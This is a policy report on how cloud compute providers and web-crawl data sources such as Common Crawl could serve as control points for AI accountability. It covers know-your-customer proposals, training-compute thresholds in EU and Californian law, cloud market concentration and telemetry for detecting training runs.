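# Compute providers and data sources as control points for AI accountability

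## How generative models depend on cloud computing and web content

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video on request. To train one, a developer runs software that processes a very large set of examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the examples well. The developer then runs the finished model on servers for users, a stage called inference or serving. Training takes data and computing power, and inference takes more computing power for every request. Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, and most copy a large part of their data from other people's websites.

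These two dependencies matter for law and regulation because a supplier can often see or refuse things that a regulator cannot. A control point is a place in the supply chain where an actor can observe, set conditions on or refuse access to something a model needs. For instance, a cloud company can ask who its customer is, and a website can block a program that copies its pages. Accountability means that someone can identify the responsible party, make it answer for its conduct and sanction it. Governments have required private firms to do this kind of work before. Banks must verify identities and stop illicit transfers of money, and airlines must keep passenger records and deny boarding in specified cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls such firms regulatory intermediaries and proposes the same role for compute providers, the companies that supply the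 computing power for training and running AI models.

### One model, from crawl to query

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, is old by now, but the public record covers its suppliers at every stage.

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web. More than 80% of its tokens (words or fragments of words) came from Common Crawl, according to Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit, founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007, that uses a program called a crawler to fetch web pages automatically and gives away the results. Amazon's cloud hosts copies of the archive, which anyone can use for free. The people who wrote the pages supplied the original material but usually had no contract with OpenAI.

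Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. According to Baack, they usually keep only pages in the chosen language, and drop pages that contain banned words or remove lines that fail a simple rule, such as ending in a punctuation mark. They also delete near-copies, and train a classifier on text of supposedly high quality to discard whatever does not resemble it. These criteria can be crude. For Pile-CC, a widely used filtered version, the examples of high-quality text were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Many developers skip this work and use a ready-made filtered version, which makes whoever filtered it another supplier. Common Crawl lists several such versions, including Google's C4 from 2019 and FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024.

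OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of chips that Microsoft provided, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, went on to host OpenAI's models. Other businesses used GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some of them sold copywriting software that was largely GPT-3 under another name. When a shopkeeper requested a product description on a copywriting firm's page, the firm's software passed the request to OpenAI's model on Microsoft's machines and returned the answer. This process involved at least seven parties: the people who wrote the web pages, Common Crawl, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, the copywriting firm and the shopkeeper.

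Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, anyone with suitable chips can host the model. Neither the developer nor its original cloud company can control who does.

### Chips, clusters and rented infrastructure

Generative models depend on AI accelerators, which are processors that specialise in doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Nvidia's H100, the common standard of comparison, cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven.

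Engineers link thousands of accelerators with fast network connections so that they can work on one model together. Such a group is called a cluster, and the building that houses it, with its power supply and cooling, is a data centre. Many developers rent computing power because data centres are so expensive to build. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

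Cloud companies rent out computing as different types of service, and the type affects what they can see of a customer's work. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) distinguishes three. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare processing capacity and runs its own software on it. With platform as a service, the cloud company also provides development tools and manages the machines. With software as a service, the customer only sends requests to a model that the cloud company operates. A firm that trains a large model usually wants bare capacity. The compute provider then knows whom it bills and how heavily the chips are used, but Heim and colleagues note that it cannot check finer details, such as what kind of data the customer trains on, without access to the customer's code and data.

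There are even fewer suppliers further up the chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because of American export controls. Its chips made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total. But a manufacturer loses track of a chip once it has sold it. Epoch AI estimates that, despite the controls, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Clouds are worth examining as well as factories mainly because a compute provider keeps the chip in its own building and deals with the customer for as long as the customer uses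 it.

### How much computation a training run takes

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers do on decimal numbers. For most language models a simple rule gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a plain explanation. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter ought to change, and that costs about four more. (Some recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token; for those, only the active ones count.)

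Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, serves here for the arithmetic and not as a picture of the current frontier. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a real run achieves 40% of that rate, one chip would need about 3,000 years for the job. A data center with 16,000 chips would need about 70 days.

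According to Epoch AI, the largest training run whose size is publicly known is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the Llama figure. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 would be several times larger.

The qualification "publicly known" matters because many developers now publish neither of the two numbers the rule needs. Epoch AI had to estimate the computation behind several language models from their benchmark scores when it compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. A compute provider is in a better position to know, because it meters the use of its chips for billing.

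The rule also covers only single training runs, so a regulator who relies on it will miss much of the computing that a developer buys and depends on. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and in 2025 the company's total computing was split roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

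### How concentrated the supply of computing power is

Three companies lead the cloud business. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each. The top three together hold about 61%. Their share was 63% a year earlier, after rising slowly for two years (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). The shares have barely moved, while the market has grown 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter.

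Those figures cover every kind of rented infrastructure, from AI training to photo storage. Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is also an imperfect guide to who controls access, because Meta has no cloud division and Google uses many of its chips for its own models, search engine and advertising. The share of computing power that outside developers could rent lies somewhere between the two statistics, but I know of no good estimate of that share or of who supplies it.

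OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, while the AI divisions of Google and Meta mostly use their parent companies' capacity. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces where the chips come from.

| Developer | Capacity, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source |
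|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, with some renting |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

Two facts weaken the case for treating a few compute providers as gatekeepers. First, Epoch AI estimates that these five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so much of the capacity lies outside the best-known relationships. Second, some customers are becoming suppliers. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and both SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies that autumn. Some cloud companies also own stakes in the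 developers they serve. A rule that assumes compute providers are independent of their customers will fit some of these arrangements badly.

### How much training data comes from web crawls

Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, of which 58% yield at least 500 characters of usable text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a higher total of over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. The archive is still only a sample of the web, because the crawler does not enter pages behind a login, which rules out much of social media, and website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask it not to crawl their sites.

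The Olmo 3 family of models gives the clearest view of how developers use the archive, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, publishes its training data. Common Crawl makes up 76% of the main corpus by weight, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the corpus in its experiments. Scientific PDFs account for nearly 14%, program code for 7% and Wikipedia for 0.04%. After the main phase, the institute trained the models further on a smaller, more selective mix of 100 billion tokens. Common Crawl made up 22.5% of that mix, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

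The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that its main training phase used 5.93 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that phase took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/150 of the Llama run. A regulator who looked only for very large purchases of computing power would miss such a model, even though it depends on web content as heavily as any other.

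It is hard to say how far this holds for the most powerful models. Baack points out that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and that the heavy users of Common Crawl are the developers who disclose their data. The leading companies may depend less on this nonprofit, but they still depend on the web.

Developers have also begun to rewrite the web text they copy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia used another company's language model to rephrase pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens for its Nemotron 3 models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that an outside firm, DatologyAI, prepared all the data and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The text still derives from the web in both cases, but a publisher who searched the corpus for its own sentences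 might not find them.

A developer needs chips whenever a model trains or runs, so a compute provider can cut off the supply at any time. The owner of a web page has less control, because a developer needs to copy the page only once. If the owner objects the following year, the page may already be in the archive, in several filtered datasets and in rephrased versions of those datasets.

Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that American and European regulatory initiatives focus on models and their uses and neglect training datasets, even though these datasets are becoming infrastructure, like roads, that shapes everything people build on it.

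### Who answers for the result

With so many suppliers, it is not obvious whom to hold responsible when a model does harm. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, start from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to attribute it to any one of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised this problem for software in 1996. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that it has since spread from teams inside a company to chains of separate companies, each of which keeps control of its own component and provides it to the others as a service.

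Cobbe and colleagues argue that a company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with in turn, but little beyond. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Assessing an AI system's risks requires knowing how the developer built it and where people use it. In many cases nobody can do this properly, because the developer often doesn't know where the system is used and the business customer doesn't know how it was built. Large providers add to the problem by writing standard contracts that reserve control over the service while disclaiming liability for what happens through it. Typically, no single firm controls the whole chain or can answer for everything that comes out of it.

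The paper accepts that one organisation may still be the right one to hold to account in a particular case, so firms cannot all avoid responsibility by pointing to the next. It argues that responsibility should depend on what each actor actually controls, with special attention to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most of its examples are businesses that build products on another company's AI service. The chain is shorter when the question is only who trained a model and on what data, and the developer is then the obvious party to ask, provided that someone can find it.

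Suppliers can have a role in accountability without being to blame. A compute provider might have a duty to know its customer, or to stop serving it, without being answerable for what the customer's model does, just as a bank that reports a suspicious transfer is not guilty of laundering the money.

### Five tests of a control point

Not every supplier makes a good control point. The five tests below are specific to this report and have no legal standing. Later sections apply them to each control in turn.

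1. **Few suppliers.** A regulator can supervise a dozen companies closely and a million hardly at all. Cloud computing does fairly well here. On the data side Common Crawl is a single organisation, but the pages it copies belong to millions of owners.
2. **Visibility.** The supplier must be able to observe the fact that matters, such as the customer's identity or the size of a training run. A website can see a crawler arrive but cannot see which model its text ends up in.
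3. **Power to act.** The supplier must be able to refuse, limit or withdraw what it supplies while doing so still makes a difference.
4. **Lack of substitutes.** A refusal achieves little if the developer can go next door, whether to a smaller cloud, a data centre abroad, its own chips or an old copy of the same web page.
5. **Limited harm to bystanders.** The measure should fall on the developer at fault. Shutting down a cloud account may also cut off thousands of people who use the developer's products, and a site that blocks every crawler also shuts out the researchers who were Common Crawl's main users for most of its history.

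A supplier can easily pass some of these tests and still be of little use as a control point. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography and can refuse to sell a machine. But it cannot know which of the chips made with that machine will train a model and which will go into a phone, and a refusal would affect the buyers of both.

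## Identifying large cloud customers and keeping records

A company that rents out ten thousand accelerators for three months learns a lot about its customer even without a legal requirement, because it negotiates a contract, checks that the customer can pay and bills for every hour of use. Several proposals would require compute providers to verify the customer's identity, keep the evidence and, in some cases, inform the government.

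### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe how a compute provider can act as a securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A securer protects a model's parameters, training data and algorithms from theft. A record keeper stores information about its customers and how much computing they use. A verifier checks details such as a customer's identity or the declared size of a training run. An enforcer restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

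Heim and colleagues rate keeping detailed records and suspending accounts as highly feasible for cloud companies, which already do both. They think identity checks would probably work if providers made them rigorous and limited them to the largest customers. They are less confident about security, because ordinary precautions probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hacking groups.

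A single rule may give a provider several roles. For instance, a provider might withhold a large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government of its training run. The provider then needs a record of the order, a way to check the proof and the power to refuse access to the cluster.

A provider could store usage data for years and release it only in response to a warrant, or it could have to report every very large training run as it happens. Heim and colleagues think stored records will often be enough. The records are mainly useful after an accident or a crime, when investigators want to trace a model back to the company that trained it. Regulators could also use anonymous totals to see who has access to computing power.

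Cloud providers already hold most of the information needed to identify large customers and keep records on them. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, which cover legal names, government identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, IP addresses and the type of device a customer uses. Providers collect this information to bill customers, detect fraud and sell them more services. They also know which hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours.

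A provider's records of how much computing it sold are more reliable than its records of who bought it. A customer can give a false name, use a borrowed credit card or hide its location, but it can hardly falsify the number of chip-hours on the provider's own meter. Identity checks are meant to make the customer records more reliable, while telemetry, which consists of signals from the chips themselves, helps the provider work out what the customer is doing.

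### A know-your-customer scheme, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the most detailed plan, which adapts the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that apply to American banks. KYC rules require a business to verify who its customer is, and who ultimately owns that customer, before serving it.

Egan and Heim propose a computation threshold so that the scheme leaves nearly all cloud customers alone. They suggest initially setting it at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, in a run that cost an estimated $50 million. Only providers with enough chips to reach the threshold would have duties, and only customers near or above it would face checks.

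A provider can count towards a threshold in chip-hours, the unit in which it already bills. Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and H100 chips that run at 40% of their peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A customer with 100,000 such chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the limit, or about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours here. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since orders of this size normally go through a sales team, and most customers will either need far less computing or know from the start that they need more than the threshold.

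Next, the provider identifies the company. It asks for proof of incorporation, the registered office, a tax number and the names of directors, board members and senior managers. It also asks who the beneficial owners are, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. For each of these people, the provider records the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number.

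The 25% test is simple to apply, but owners can evade it fairly easily. If five investors each own 20% of a company, none of them meets it, and the provider has to investigate whether one of them controls the company by other means. Heim and colleagues point out that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers, and think compute providers may have to do the same when a rich and determined customer is hiding its identity.

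The provider then checks the answers against official registers, asks for a general description of the planned work and, where relevant, finds out whether the customer will sublet the chips. It keeps monitoring the customer after the contract starts, because the customer might buy far more computing than its stated project needs, or claim to be serving a finished model when its usage looks more like training.

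Some customers would also trigger a report to the government. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs, including:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- money of unclear origin
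- a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need

Some of these signs are much more useful than others. A clerk can check for a match with the Entity List, but a manager's current post at a Chinese university may mean nothing. If a government asked for every such case, it would receive many reports about ordinary researchers. A report need not lead to a refusal. The government would need a separate rule to bar a listed company from large amounts of computing, and Egan and Heim recommend changing the export regulations for that purpose.

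Finally, the provider keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away. The plan gives no retention period, which is a significant gap because people may discover the harm a model does long after its developer has closed the account.

The obvious way to evade the scheme is to split a large project across several accounts or clouds so that each piece stays under the threshold. A single provider can look for related accounts, but it cannot see its competitors' customers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and want the US government to explain how they can do so without breaking antitrust law. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

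Customers can also use shell companies to avoid being identified. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful for this. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which took most companies out of the register.

### The training thresholds in European and Californian law

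Governments have adopted such thresholds, but they have placed the duties on developers rather than cloud providers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

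California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the European and Californian thresholds, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, exceeds both.

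Neither law requires a cloud company to confirm what the developer declares. A developer that stayed silent might escape notice for some time, especially if it never released the model. Cloud records would give regulators an independent check, and this is probably the best argument for combining the two approaches.

Critics object that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better methods let developers get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a little over two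 years. Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each request. This is inference, so it does not count towards a training threshold.

Egan and Heim accept much of the point about efficiency. They want the government to review the threshold regularly, and they concede that it would miss some dangerous models, such as specialised ones that need little computing but could help design chemical weapons. Existing laws also allow some adjustment. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

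The main defence of a threshold is that it is only an easy first step in choosing whom to look at. A regulator can then use better evidence, such as tests of the model itself, to decide what a developer must do. I find this convincing for customer identification, where including a harmless company means a few days of paperwork, but much less convincing for heavy duties that depend on the threshold alone.

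Heavier use of inference is also less of a problem for KYC than for the training laws, because a provider could count all the accelerator time a customer rents, whatever it is for. Heim and colleagues observe that this total sets an upper limit on the size of any single job. A rule based on the total would cover a company that serves a powerful model on 50,000 chips, but it would also cover a weather service or film studio that rented enough time.

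### What banks' experience suggests

The evidence from about fifty years of identity checks in banking is not very encouraging. American banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, investigate the riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers more than identity checks.

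The benefits look small beside these costs. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole system recovers less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. This comparison leaves out the crimes the rules deter and the evidence they give prosecutors, but nobody has shown that these other benefits are large enough to make up the difference.

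Checks also fail when the people who should make them have little reason to. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms were supposed to identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all.

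Penalties seem to improve compliance with reporting rules. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but evasion also rose. Banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000, so customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime.

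Compute providers would have some advantages over banks. They would need to examine perhaps a few dozen customers closely, while a bank has millions, and each contract would be large enough to pay for a thorough check. Structuring, or splitting activity into smaller pieces to avoid scrutiny, is also harder. A launderer loses little by making ten deposits instead of one, but a developer that splits a training run across ten clouds loses the fast connections between its chips.

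Cloud providers would have some disadvantages compared with banks in identifying suspicious customers. Banks have had an international standard-setter, the Financial Action Task Force, since 1989, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Nothing similar exists for cloud computing. Banks also look for signs of known crimes, such as fraud and drug dealing, whereas training a large model is usually legal. Unless a government defines what it wants to know, a provider has little basis for calling a customer suspicious.

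### The American attempt to identify foreign customers

The United States came close to a general requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, originally because of foreign hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

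President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for rules requiring cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on a large, closely connected cluster. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' identities.

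The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers export controls, combined the two orders in a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft would have required each American provider to write a customer identification programme and collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, the provider would also have had to verify that person's identity. It could choose any method that gave it a reasonable belief about who the person was, and it would have needed procedures for refusing or closing accounts that it could not verify.

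This design covered more customers than Egan and Heim's plan but required less scrutiny of each one. The identity rules set no minimum amount of computing and applied even to free trials. They also covered services that have little to do with training models, such as proxy servers and the networks that store copies of web pages close to readers. The table compares both schemes with the rules for banks.

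| | US banks | Egan and Heim | BIS draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the firm verifies | Anyone who opens an account | Customers near or above a computing threshold | Foreign customers of any size |
| Beneficial owners | Holders of 25%, plus one person in control | Holders of 25% and anyone in substantial control | The same, but verified only if foreign |
| What the firm reports | Suspicious activity and cash transactions over $10,000 | Customers who fit a high-risk profile | Foreign customers' training of certain large models |
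| How long it keeps identity records | Five years after the account closes | No period given | Two years after the account closes or was last used |

The exemption for Americans was a weak point. Providers would rely mainly on customers' own statements to tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and BIS asked the public whether the required data would be enough to do this. The rule was meant to catch deceptive customers, but they could have avoided it by posing as Americans or by opening accounts with the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers, which it did not cover. It also would not have addressed a dangerous model that an American company was training at home.

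Responses to the rule were mixed. In an earlier consultation, companies had told BIS that cloud providers follow no common standard for identifying customers and normally ask only for an email address and a means of payment. Some respondents thought skilled attackers would evade any check, and others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the rule's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, backed customer identification but wanted to delay the reports on AI training until American allies had adopted matching rules.

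President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, because his own 2021 order remained in force. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the draft as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. That September, Ramzanali (2025) noted signs of support from the new administration and urged Congress to have BIS finish the rule without the AI reports, in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper *How to Regulate the Cloud*. There is no sign that BIS has done so.

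### The privacy objection

i2Coalition (2024), the trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the draft partly on privacy grounds. It warned that the draft would harm many companies, national security, and internet users around the world who want to keep sensitive personal and commercial information secure. This warning deserves to be taken seriously because someone renting a small server for a personal website would have had to supply the same basic information as a company with a vast cluster, and every provider would have held more personal data that thieves could steal. The risk would have been greatest for people who publish anonymously because they fear their governments.

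Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of advanced AI can avoid most of this. It concerns a few companies with very large bills, and data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals much more than companies. The provider already holds most of the information and doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data. Governments could also work with anonymous totals and ask for details only when they have a specific reason.

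The reply is strong for a scheme with a high threshold, but it does not justify the 2024 draft, which set no threshold for its identity checks. Even the narrow scheme collects some personal data, because the GDPR covers the home addresses and dates of birth of a company's beneficial owners. But a few hundred such records are a modest intrusion, and these people have usually given the same details to a bank.

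Commercial secrecy is harder to protect, because a developer that explains why it needs a cluster reveals part of its plans to a cloud provider that may sell a competing model.

### Where a duty exists in late 2026

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom appear to impose no general duty on cloud providers to identify their customers. American companies may not deal with people on sanctions lists, so large cloud providers screen for those names, but that is a much narrower task than establishing who every customer is. EU law requires online marketplaces to identify their traders and domain registries to verify who registers a name, but neither rule covers renting out processors.

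China comes closest to requiring cloud providers to identify their large customers. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes network operators obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain registration and online publishing. The large Chinese clouds apply real-name checks to accounts in mainland China. These rules are part of the general policing of the internet and do not single out customers who train large models.

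American export controls have begun to require customer identification for particular chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed certain exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient used rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November some exporters have needed to know where a data centre's customers and their parent companies are headquartered. Both rules are meant to keep computing power from particular countries, and neither would help a regulator find an American or European developer that had broken a safety law.

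### When the cloud company is also the developer

All these schemes rely on a cloud company to monitor a separate customer, but the largest developers often don't fit this arrangement. Google and Meta mostly train on their own chips, and a duty on companies that offer cloud services would not apply to Meta, which has no cloud business. Identity checks are pointless in both cases because the user is already known. Regulators still lack a record of each developer's computing from someone other than the developer.

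Heim and colleagues propose that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim also favour a definition of compute provider that could include in-house data centres, though they think the US government would probably need new legal authority for it. Such a rule would require Google and Meta to keep records about themselves. This would be useful because false records could carry penalties. But the companies would still be reporting on themselves, a weakness that independent cloud records would correct, so an outside auditor would have to check the records.

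OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies, some of which are also their investors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission examined these three relationships in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It found that the investors had gained rights to consultation, a degree of control and a share of revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. It also found the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

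Because of these ties, Microsoft or Amazon may learn more about such a developer than a provider without them would, but it also has more to lose by reporting a violation or suspending service. It would lose revenue and reduce the value of its shares in the developer. The influence can also be hard to classify in law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

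Records are further complicated when developers use several clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic do so for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the scarcity of chips, but as a result no single provider knows how much computing either company uses. A regulator would have to add up reports from all their providers.

Ramzanali describes the parent companies of the three largest clouds as suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the same companies, and notes that private discounts and high switching costs discourage customers from leaving. The paper's main remedy for the conflict of interest is structural separation, which would bar a company that rents out computing infrastructure from also owning AI models or the applications that run on them. An independent Amazon Web Services, for example, would have no AI model of its own to protect.

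A neutrality rule would require clouds to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality, and would ban fees for moving data out. Other proposals would make it easier to move data and workloads between clouds, designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, and restrict ownership by foreign adversaries. Most of these are competition measures, and some would make cloud companies less effective as enforcers. A developer that can move its work cheaply can also leave quickly when a provider starts asking questions. Neutrality would also limit a provider's freedom to turn away a customer it merely distrusts, but the provider could still refuse a customer when the law required it, because the duty to serve covers only lawful and reasonable use.

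Ramzanali leaves out private clouds, arguing that companies of all sizes run their own computers and that this does not distort the market. Ramzanali acknowledges that developers could therefore remain vertically integrated by building their own data centres, citing Meta as an example. Customer checks, like separation, would give companies a reason to do this, if they could afford the tens of billions of dollars that a leading data centre now costs.

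## Measuring what rented AI chips are used for

A compute provider that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer does with the chips. The same ten thousand chips can be used to train one large model or forty small ones, answer requests from the public, or simulate the weather. The European and Californian thresholds count only computation used for training, so a regulator checking a developer's declaration needs to know how much computation the developer used and what kind of work it was. Providers can estimate both without reading the customer's code or data. Their estimates of the amount are already useful. Methods for distinguishing training from other work look promising, but the evidence comes mostly from small experiments.

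### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and learned that providers often collect technical data about customers' jobs to run their services better. The data come in layers, each showing the jobs in more detail.

| Data | Examples | What they reveal | Do providers collect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Yes |
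| Cluster readings | Electrical power, traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and in what rhythm | Yes, for maintenance |
| Chip counters | Processor and memory activity | How hard each chip works, and on what kind of task | Some do |
| Code and data | Programs, training text, model settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | No |

Cloud contracts normally keep providers out of the bottom row, and none of the methods described here needs it.

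Training is recognisable in the two middle rows because it is regular. The chips repeat the same training step, and in a large cluster they must exchange results before starting the next one. Thousands of chips therefore speed up and slow down together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Serving a model has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as serving.

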